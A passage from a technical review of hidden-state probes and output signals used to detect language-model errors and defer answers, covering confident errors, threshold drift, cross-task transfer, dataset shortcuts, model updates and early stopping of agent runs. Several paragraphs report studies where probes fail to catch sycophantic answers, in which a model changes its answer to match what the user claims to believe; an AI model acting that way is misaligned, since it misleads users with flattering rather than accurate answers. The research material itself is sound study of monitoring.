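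A linear probe trained under one type of prompt to separate errors on known facts from right answers worked almost as well under the other types, with a difference of less than 5%. The model made partly different errors under each type, so the probe had probably learned something more general than the wording of one prompt. However, the questions all came from the same dataset.

Simhi and colleagues also compared methods by how many high-certainty errors they would prevent on facts the model knows. Probes did better than methods based on uncertainty or special prompts, but the comparison puts uncertainty methods at a disadvantage because the researchers selected the errors for high certainty. Probes also did only slightly worse on these errors than on errors in general, which is better evidence that they detect something other than uncertainty. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in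 the training data to 65% improved the probe, and it beat existing methods by 1% to 5%.

In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week, reached 7,800 instead of 1,820, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. A probe gave the reasoning an error score of 0.932. Probes can also detect features of the text or problem that tend to accompany errors, so the score does not establish the paper's claim that the model knows it is wrong in such cases.

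### Confident errors in financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on confident errors, using a strict definition of confidence. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions from FinQA and TAT-QA by calculating figures, such as a percentage change, from excerpts of company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it within 2%, allowing for differences in units. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

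The excerpt contains the numbers the model needs, so most of these errors come from misusing available information rather than from missing or false knowledge. Cheang and colleagues' findings about factual recall therefore provide little evidence about these errors.

The main probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the generated tokens, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Wang compared it with three token-probability scores and P(True), each on its own and all together in a classifier trained on the same graded answers as the probe. The table gives AUROCs among confident answers only.

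| Questions | Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Prefill probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA | Llama | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA | Gemma | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA | Qwen | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA | Llama | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA | Gemma | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

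On FinQA, the answer probe beat the trained combination by 0.109 to 0.161, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. The results on TAT-QA are less certain because each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors there. When a probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its AUROC over all answers fell by 0.07 to 0.16.

The probe's lead over the combined output signals was largest when the model had the right numbers but miscalculated, or got the sign wrong. On these errors, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.81 and the combined signals scored 0.47 to 0.61. The lead was smaller when the model picked the wrong number, such as one from another year.

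Wang simulated deferral to reviewers who could check 20% of all FinQA answers. Ranking answers by the probe's score would send reviewers 40% of Qwen's confident errors, compared with 23% for P(True). The figures were 26% and 7% for Llama, and 33% and 22% for Gemma. The probe therefore makes better use of reviewers' time than P(True), but most confident errors would still go unreviewed.

This is good evidence that hidden states add information beyond output confidence, but it overstates how much they show about the model's own error. In a pilot on FinQA, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights had an AUROC of 0.625, which it could reach only by using surface features of the text. The prefill probe's high scores on FinQA also suggest that much of the signal may come from the difficulty of the question or excerpt. Wang did not test a text classifier, so it is unclear how much of the probe's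 lead requires hidden states.

### Why a semantic entropy probe should miss these errors

The training labels for a semantic entropy probe (SEP) don't separate confident errors from correct answers. A question that gets ten identical wrong answers is labeled "low" entropy, the same as a question the model consistently gets right. A correctness probe is trained with that first question labeled "wrong".

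A more accurate SEP would not solve this. Even if a probe could predict perfectly whether Qwen's eight extra answers on FinQA would all agree with the first, a system that delivered only the unanimous answers would still be wrong on 23% of them, and the probe would not help it choose which of them to defer. An imperfect SEP might do a little better by accident, if the questions that the model gets confidently wrong resemble those on which its answers vary.

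*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers indirect evidence that the training label matters. It trained probes to predict whether at least one of six answers was right. These probes separated uncertain errors from confident ones with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for the entropy of the first token. Weaker separation is better here because a deferral signal should give both kinds of error low scores. A SEP is trained to predict an entropy measure, so it would probably separate them more strongly and rate confident errors as safer than uncertain ones.

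No published study seems to have tested a semantic entropy probe (SEP) on confident errors alone. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy computed from samples, Wang discusses SEPs without testing one, and none of the 14 methods Kim and colleagues compared is a SEP. A direct test would be to train a SEP and a correctness probe on the same questions and layer, then compare their AUROCs on new questions where all the sampled answers agree.

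## What happens when the questions or the model change

A deployed probe is eventually used on questions unlike those in its training data, and operators update or replace the acting model. Either change creates a distribution shift, meaning that the probe's inputs differ from the data it was trained on. The probe may then become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which lowers its AUROC. Or the ranking may hold while the scores rise or fall together, so the old threshold defers too many answers or too few. Operators can correct the threshold with a few graded answers, but they usually need a new probe to fix a poor ranking.

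### Threshold drift

Suppose a probe gives each answer an error score, with higher scores for likelier errors, and the scores follow a normal distribution. To defer 10% of answers, the operator sets the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The questions then change, and every score rises by half a standard deviation. The threshold is now only 0.78 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of answers above it is

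$$P(Z > 1.28 - 0.50) = 0.22$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The system defers 22% of answers, more than twice as many as its reviewers expected. If every score had fallen by half a standard deviation, it would defer less than 4%. The AUROC is the same in all three cases, because adding a constant to every score does not change their order.

The operator can move the threshold to the 90th percentile of the new scores, which brings the deferral rate back to 10% and requires no graded answers. But if the scores rose because the new questions are harder, deferring 22% of them could be right, and the operator can only find out by grading answers.

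A change in the model's error rate can cause the same problem. Suppose 35% of answers were wrong in the training data but only 10% are wrong in use, and the scores of right and wrong answers each keep their old distribution. The AUROC again stays the same, but the probe's error probabilities are now too high. If $e$ is the probe's estimate, $\pi$ the old error rate and $\pi'$ the new one, Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate $e'$:

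$$\frac{e'}{1-e'} = \frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

An answer with an estimate of 0.50 really has a 17% chance of being wrong.

The observer probe that Rathmayr and colleagues fitted to detect unsupported answers did worse on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 than on all answers together. They measured its yes–no classifications with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, F1 was 0.76 on all answers, of which 34.9% contained unsupported claims, and 0.40 on the answers of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, where the rate was about 10%. The cut-off explains only part of this drop. F1 also tends to be lower when errors are rare, and the probe ranked these answers less well.

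### Transfer between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested how well probes rank answers on tasks they were not fitted to. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B with seven datasets. Three, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA, contain general factual questions. The others are SQuAD, BioASQ (biology) and two mathematical sets, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP. A language model graded the answers. For each dataset, the researchers fitted an L2-regularized logistic regression to a hidden state from the end of the answer and tested it on the other six.

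The probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but lost much of their AUROC when transferred between these sets and biology or mathematics questions. Results were similar for the other models, at a second layer and at a second token position.

To explain this, the researchers compared the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and NQ probes but below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with lower similarity tended to lose more AUROC (correlation 0.59). They also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of absolute weights that sets many weights to zero. These did about as well as the ordinary probes. The sparse TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30% of the hidden-state numbers they used, while most pairs shared less than 15%.

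"Orthogonal" overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Many of the probes may therefore have been more similar than expected by chance. A correlation of 0.59 also leaves about two-thirds of the variation in lost AUROC unexplained.

A probe trained on a mixture of six tasks still did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of six separate probes, one per task, also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh, even with the weights optimized on graded answers from that task. A more complex design, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

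However, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes. A single direction can therefore work fairly well on all seven tasks, but training produced it only with graded answers from all seven. Adding up the specialized probes' weight vectors worked about as well, so the joint probe may combine several signals instead of using one shared signal of correctness.

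### Conformal prediction as a fallback

If the ranking is unreliable on a new task, the system can at least become more cautious. Azizian and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the correctness scores of known wrong answers. Suppose an operator has 99 wrong answers and wants to deliver at most 30% of future ones. The method puts the threshold at the 70th-lowest score. A new wrong answer from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 scores, and 30 of those gaps lie above the threshold.

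This guarantee does not cover a new task, because wrong answers there may score differently. A multi-task version therefore sets a stricter threshold to allow for differences between tasks. The researchers trained probes on six datasets, tested them on the seventh, and aimed to deliver at most 30% of the seventh's wrong answers. The table gives averages over the held-out tasks, and the 80th percentile across tests of the share of wrong answers delivered.

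| Threshold | Wrong answers delivered | 80th percentile | Right answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was much safer, but it withheld three-quarters of the right answers. As a rough example, suppose the acting model gets 70% of questions right and these averages apply. With the ordinary threshold, the system would defer 53% of questions, and 16% of delivered answers would be wrong. With the multi-task version, it would defer 81% of questions, and 14% of delivered answers would be wrong, so an operator would gain little from the extra deferrals.

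### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can score well by detecting something that accompanies errors in its training data but not elsewhere. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a shortcut in the RAGTruth dataset. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). Llama-2-7B makes far more unsupported claims in the business descriptions than in the other two.

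The researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The table compares this rule with published results for an SEP, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (SAPLMA), and the two versions of ReDeEP, the detector that SEReDeEP builds on.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| SEP | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by passage | 0.746 |

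The results imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set contained unsupported claims, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 flawed answers, or 54%, and flags 27 of 224 sound ones, or 12%. The AUROC of a yes–no rule is

$$\frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} = 0.712$$

The rule cannot tell a good business description from a bad one, yet it nearly matches detectors that read the model's hidden states.

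A similar score does not prove that the detectors use the same shortcut, but the information is easy to read from Llama's hidden states, where a linear probe could identify the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA themselves, its AUROC was 0.75 on the whole collection but only 0.55 to 0.60 within each task, so most of its apparent performance came from telling the tasks apart. An operator can check for this by measuring AUROC separately for each type of question.

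The team next trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where a language model graded Llama's answers. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.55 and flagged nearly every answer as a hallucination, so both its ranking and its threshold failed. ReDeEP scored 0.52 and a logistic regression 0.51. The logistic regression's AUROCs closely match the average of its recall on right and wrong answers, which suggests that the team computed them from yes-or-no verdicts. If so, a bad threshold could partly explain its low score. The test did not include an SEP.

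Probes trained on RAGTruth sometimes transfer to other datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues trained observer probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. Their probes averaged the hidden states over the whole answer and learned from six models' output, which may explain why they transferred better. Answers written to be false may also be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

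Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). Azizian and colleagues report a loss of accuracy of roughly 20%, while Dubanowska and colleagues describe the result as random. The two accounts agree if accuracy started near 70%, since a loss of 20 points would leave it at chance. The classifier may have learned another shortcut, which is to detect sentences that are true and contain no negation. In training data without negated sentences, every true sentence fits that description, so adding more data of the same kind cannot teach the classifier to detect truth instead.

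### Evidence for a general direction

A probe trained on many tasks has fewer shortcuts available, because a feature that predicts errors in one dataset often fails in another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* with 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They fitted linear probes on outputs of Llama-2-7B's attention heads, which are parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They tested the probes on eight datasets from three tasks: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

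| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Also other datasets from the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Also the test dataset itself | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA reached 82.3% on new questions from that set but did worse on other datasets than asking the model. Probes trained on a wide range of datasets did better than asking the model. The variety of training questions mattered more than their number, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. An operator who can grade only 400 answers may therefore do better to spread them over 40 kinds of question than to use only trivia.

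These results conflict less with the findings on orthogonal directions than the titles suggest. Logistic regression lost ten points of accuracy when the test dataset was left out of the training data. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the remaining accuracy is well above chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasize the loss. Most of the false answers in the 49 datasets, however, were wrong options from multiple-choice tests or text that another model wrote to be false. Lee and colleagues found that a direction fitted on prewritten texts can drop to chance on the acting model's own answers. The table is therefore good evidence that models represent the truth of a text in a fairly general way, but weaker evidence that one probe can detect a model's own errors in every setting.

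Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and task-specific directions exist side by side. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, where the model had changed a correct or incorrect answer to match what the user claimed to believe.

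One probe did even worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so false statements were the expected ones. A system that used this probe would tend to defer right answers and deliver wrong ones. A single probe trained on all the sets together worked well on every one, much like the joint probe for seven tasks.

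Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes. The ordinary cosine treats all directions in the hidden states as equally important, although the data vary much more along some than others. They weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

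The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, suppose $w_A = (1,1)$ and $w_B = (1,-1)$, which are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$, so the two probes would rank most answers similarly.

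The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe must also rank answers well. Operators cannot use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will transfer, because computing it requires a probe already trained on the new task. But the result shows that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence against a shared signal.

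### Why transfer results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how similar the tasks are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) fitted sparse classifiers to individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ, where the classifier trained on NQ itself had 0.70. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used the same kind of classifier with six subject domains and reached the opposite conclusion, because the average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 across domains.

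Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the Gemma experiment, the classifier trained on BioASQ scored 0.97 on BioASQ but only 0.63 and 0.65 on the other two sets. BioASQ's many yes–no questions may again be part of the cause. A high score on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to which training set will transfer best.

The meaning of "wrong" also varies between experiments. In RAGTruth, an answer is wrong if any part of it is not supported by the source, even if that part is true, whereas in TriviaQA it is wrong if it does not match the reference. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. Neither a linear probe nor a more complex design transferred reliably, which the paper attributes to differences in answer format and type of error. A probe can fail when the definition of an error changes, even if it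 still detects what it learned to detect.

Clean training labels can matter more than similarity between the training and test questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU exam questions. These probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that lucky guesses make the labels of multiple-choice questions less reliable.

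How well a probe transfers to new questions also depends on its layer. *DECK* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and tested them on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.74 at all four layers tested. On SelfAware, the probes at layers 16 and 32 failed, while those at layers 8 and 24 had a weak signal. Cross-validation on TriviaQA would not have revealed this difference. To choose a layer for new tasks, a developer can hold out one whole dataset at a time instead of a random part of each.

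Carmichael tested an especially distant transfer, applying a probe trained on next-token loss in Wikipedia text to question answering. The probe flagged 20% of answers and caught about one in eight of the errors that output confidence had missed. This is weak evidence of transfer, because flagging 20% of answers at random would catch about one in five of those errors.

### How other signals respond to the same change

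Semantic entropy probes (SEPs) generalized better to unseen tasks than correctness probes did, and signals such as sequence likelihood and semantic entropy have no trained weights of their own that could learn a shortcut. All of these signals still need a threshold for deciding when to defer.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds for 19 methods transfer between datasets. They set each threshold on 500 graded answers to catch a target share of errors, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. If the target is 80% and the threshold catches 66%, the deviation is 0.14. They averaged this deviation over targets from 0 to 100%. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B, by the dataset used to set the threshold.

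| Signal | TriviaQA | NQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

The probe's threshold carried over well from one set of factual questions to another but poorly from mathematics. Semantic entropy's threshold was more stable than the probe's, and the thresholds for P(True) and stated confidence were less stable. This comparison measures only how well thresholds carry over, so a score unrelated to correctness would also do well. For example, a random score that flags 80% of errors on one dataset flags about 80% of errors on any other, along with about 80% of the right answers.

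Trained output-only rejectors have the same weakness as probes. One of the 19 methods, LARS, trains a small model on the question, the answer and the token probabilities. On GPT-4o mini, its average deviation was 0.05 with a threshold set on TriviaQA and 0.29 with one set on GSM8K. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem with a recalibration method that learned how token probability relates to agreement between answers. The method was well calibrated on familiar data, but on a different set of mathematics problems it was less well calibrated than the raw token probabilities.

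Changing the prompt can affect a deferral signal even when the questions stay the same. Bakman and colleagues found that spelling mistakes and earlier conversation had little effect on most of the 19 methods. Instructing the model to be confident and avoid hesitation harmed performance more, especially for signals based on token probabilities in GPT-4o mini. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected. An operator who edits the system prompt should therefore test the deferral signal again.

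A probe trained on a broad range of data can still beat signals that need no training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, probes trained on 41 datasets were about five points more accurate on unseen tasks than asking the model, and eight to ten points more accurate than answer probability. An operator who has graded answers from only one task, but expects questions from other tasks, has less reason to prefer a probe.

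### Updates to the acting model

Switching to a different model requires a new probe, but an existing probe may still work on an updated version of the same model, which starts from similar weights.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested whether probes keep working as a model changes during its initial training. A correctness probe fitted to OLMo 3 after 200,000 training steps still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Probes for Apertus-8B scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later checkpoints, but a version that used LoRA adapters fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The paper concludes that the link between hidden states and correctness is a fixed property of the architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because Carmichael found a model that lost its signal during training.

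Fine-tuning a model can improve the accuracy of an old probe. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to judge whether texts were true, then tested probes fitted to the original model on the fine-tuned one. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the difference of means. They kept the old threshold, so both it and the probes' ranking of texts must still have worked. But this was a favorable case, because the fine-tuning taught the model the same distinction that the probes detect. Fine-tuning for another purpose, such as a friendlier tone, could have a different effect.

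Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested more typical updates, though with probes that detect harmful requests rather than wrong answers. He trained the probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The probes remained usable, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe can therefore keep working after an update while still relying on the same shortcut, in this case harmful-sounding wording.

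Training for conversation also changes how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes to base and chat versions of Llama and tested whether probes trained on ordinary statements could detect sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 for the respective chat versions. A developer who fits a probe to a base model should not assume that it detects every kind of error in the chat model.

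A server may run the same weights at a different numeric precision or process a different number of requests together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how these settings affect probe accuracy. For hidden states from the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. For generated tokens, it changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Accuracy changed more when more of the text differed, so the change came mostly from the new text and not directly from rounding errors.

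Larger changes in precision may be riskier. *DECK* found an average cosine of 0.98 between Llama's hidden states with 4-bit and 16-bit weights, and concluded that the difference was slight. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 differ by $\sqrt{2-2\times 0.98} = 0.2$ times their length, which could exceed the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. The paper's probe worked about equally well at both precisions, but the researchers had fitted it separately for each. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, the AUROC dropped by between 0.02 and 0.16. It is safest to fit the probe with the deployed model's settings.

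### Refitting and access

After an update, the operator can run the new model on a stored set of questions with reference answers. The old grades don't apply where the answers have changed, so the operator has to grade again. Comparing the old probe's scores with the new grades shows whether the probe still ranks answers reliably or needs to be replaced. An operator without reference answers could instead refit an SEP on recent traffic.

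A deployed system also needs regular checks on real cases. The deferral rate is easy to monitor, but it can stay at 10% while the probe's ranking falls to chance. To catch this, someone has to grade a random sample of delivered answers. If 10% of delivered answers are wrong, a sample of 200 estimates that error rate to within about four percentage points. Grading some deferred answers as well shows whether the system is still deferring the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

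When a company keeps its model's weights private, its customers cannot do any of this themselves, though the company can. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that probes already run in production as monitors for misuse, so the method is practical at scale. A company could offer its customers a correctness score without revealing any hidden states. Customers would still need to test the score on their own questions and repeat the test after every update. Without such a score, they can use output-only signals or an observer probe, though the probe's threshold may still need resetting when the acting model changes.

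There is much less evidence from the most capable models. Azizian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, probes transferred better on Mistral-7B (77.1% accuracy) and Llama-2-13B (73.9%) than on Llama-2-7B (70.5%), which suggests that stronger models may have a clearer general signal. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies a fixed probe to fine-tuned versions of much newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but that probe separates true statements from false ones and does not predict the model's own errors. Stronger models also make fewer errors to train a probe on, and an operator may have to collect enough errors again for each release.

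## Probes in agents and long outputs

An agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing an action such as a search or a purchase, receiving the result, and choosing again. A deferral system for an agent has to decide repeatedly whether to defer, and it has poorer labels than for single questions. Often the only label is whether the whole task succeeded, so a developer who trains a probe on step 3 has to label that step with the run's outcome. Some of these labels are misleading, because a run that fails through a mistake in step 9 may have had no mistake in step 3. Errors also carry forward. An agent that misreads a recipe at the start may take ten more steps that all make sense given the misreading.

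### How false alarms add up

Suppose a probe raises a false alarm with probability $a$ at each step of a sound run, and that the steps are independent. Over $n$ steps, the share of sound runs it stops is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$. A 2% false-alarm rate would be excellent for single questions, but here it stops nearly two-thirds of the runs that would have succeeded. To stop only 10% of them, the rate per step would have to be about 0.2%, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of sound steps.

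Alarms in a real run are not independent, because neighboring steps share most of their text. Suppose 2% of sound runs trigger a false alarm at each step. Over 50 steps, the system could stop anywhere from 2% of sound runs, if the same runs trigger every alarm, to all of them, if each alarm occurs in a different run. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole runs.

### Stopping failing runs early

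Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds this way in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested agents in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from multi-step recipes, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a request. Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters each made 800 runs in each environment. After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression probe scored the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. Each round had its own probe, trained to predict whether a run still in progress would eventually fail. The system aborted the run if the score exceeded that round's threshold.

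How early the signal appears depends on the model and the task. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 in round 1. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was 0.591 in round 1 and 0.896 by round 3. For Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the probe was close to chance for the first two rounds.

The thresholds are set to avoid stopping runs that would succeed. Each round has a budget, the minimum share of successful runs that must pass it. The system uses the strictest threshold for which a 95% lower confidence bound on that share meets the budget. With 100 successful runs for calibration and a budget of 90%, the threshold can stop at most four of them. With fewer than 29 successful runs at the same budget, no threshold qualifies, so the round stops nothing.

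Ruan and colleagues then tried all 46,656 combinations of six possible budgets per round on a separate set of runs. For a target of 90%, they chose the combination that saved the most tokens among those in which at least 92% of successful runs survived every round. The extra two points guard against choosing a combination that did well by luck. The table gives the percentage of generated tokens saved, compared with the best policy that checks only once.

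| Environment | Model | One check, 90% target | Six checks, 90% target | Six checks, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

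Giving every round the same budget saved at most 8.3%, so most of the benefit comes from being strict only in the rounds where the probe works. The share of successful runs allowed to finish was close to the target on average, but individual repetitions missed it. In a check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, up to four of 20 repetitions fell below the target despite the extra margin. An operator who needs a guarantee has to test the finished system on new successful runs. Even if the system stops none of them, the test needs at least 149 runs for a 98% target and 299 for 99%.

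The savings also shrink when successes are rare. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. The probe's AUROC was still 0.764, but there were too few successes to justify strict thresholds, and the system saved 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target.

Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with an output-only rejector trained on token probabilities, text length and the number of error messages so far. The rejector was barely better than chance in round 1. At the 95% target, it saved 24.8% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, while the probe saved 42.2%. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the rejector saved 9.9% and the probe 41.6%. Adding the rejector's features to the probe did not improve it further.

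However, the rejector did not use the text of the task, so some of the probe's lead in round 1 may come from recognizing hard recipes. Each TextCraft task has eight runs, so one could compare failed and successful runs of the same task. The experiment also had no self-report baseline.

### Handing over a run partway

Aborting a run that has a probability $q$ of success gives up that chance and saves the remaining computation. If a person takes over instead, the task may still succeed, so a false alarm wastes some of the person's time but need not lose the success. When the person is reliable and has time, the system can therefore use a much stricter threshold than Ruan and colleagues did. But a handover also creates work that an abort doesn't, because the agent may already have filled a basket or sent a message, and the person has to find out what it did and perhaps undo it. Ruan and colleagues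 measured only the tokens saved, not what happened to the tasks afterwards.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for handing over to a stronger model in the middle of an answer. Let $q_t$ be the estimated probability, after step $t$ of $T$, that the small model's finished answer will be right, and let $\kappa$ be the cost of each further step. As in the rule for single decisions, $m$ is the cost of deferring and $r$ the stronger model's error rate. Handing over now is better than finishing the answer when

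$$q_t < 1 - m - r + (T-t)\kappa$$

The last term is the cost of the remaining steps, which handing over would avoid. With $m = 0.15$, $r = 0.10$, $\kappa = 0.002$ and 40 steps, the threshold falls from 0.828 after the first step to 0.75 after the last.

This rule hands over too early because it doesn't account for the option of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation with these costs, where the small model was right 60% of the time, it handed over 62% of questions after one token. Shaikh computes the optimal rule backwards from the last step. Waiting one more step costs only 0.002, so the optimal rule keeps the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, when it jumps to 0.75. The optimal rule reached 96.0% accuracy at a compute cost of 0.111 per question, compared with 93.4% and 0.129 for the simpler rule.

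In the theory, each new signal $e_t$ updates the estimate by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = \frac{q_{t-1}}{1-q_{t-1}} \times \frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probabilities of the signal in answers that turn out right and wrong, respectively. If $q_{t-1}$ is 0.60 and the signal is twice as common in wrong answers, $q_t$ falls to 0.43. The formula assumes that signals are independent given the outcome. Signals from neighboring tokens are not, so the update can count the same evidence several times and push $q_t$ too close to 0 or 1.

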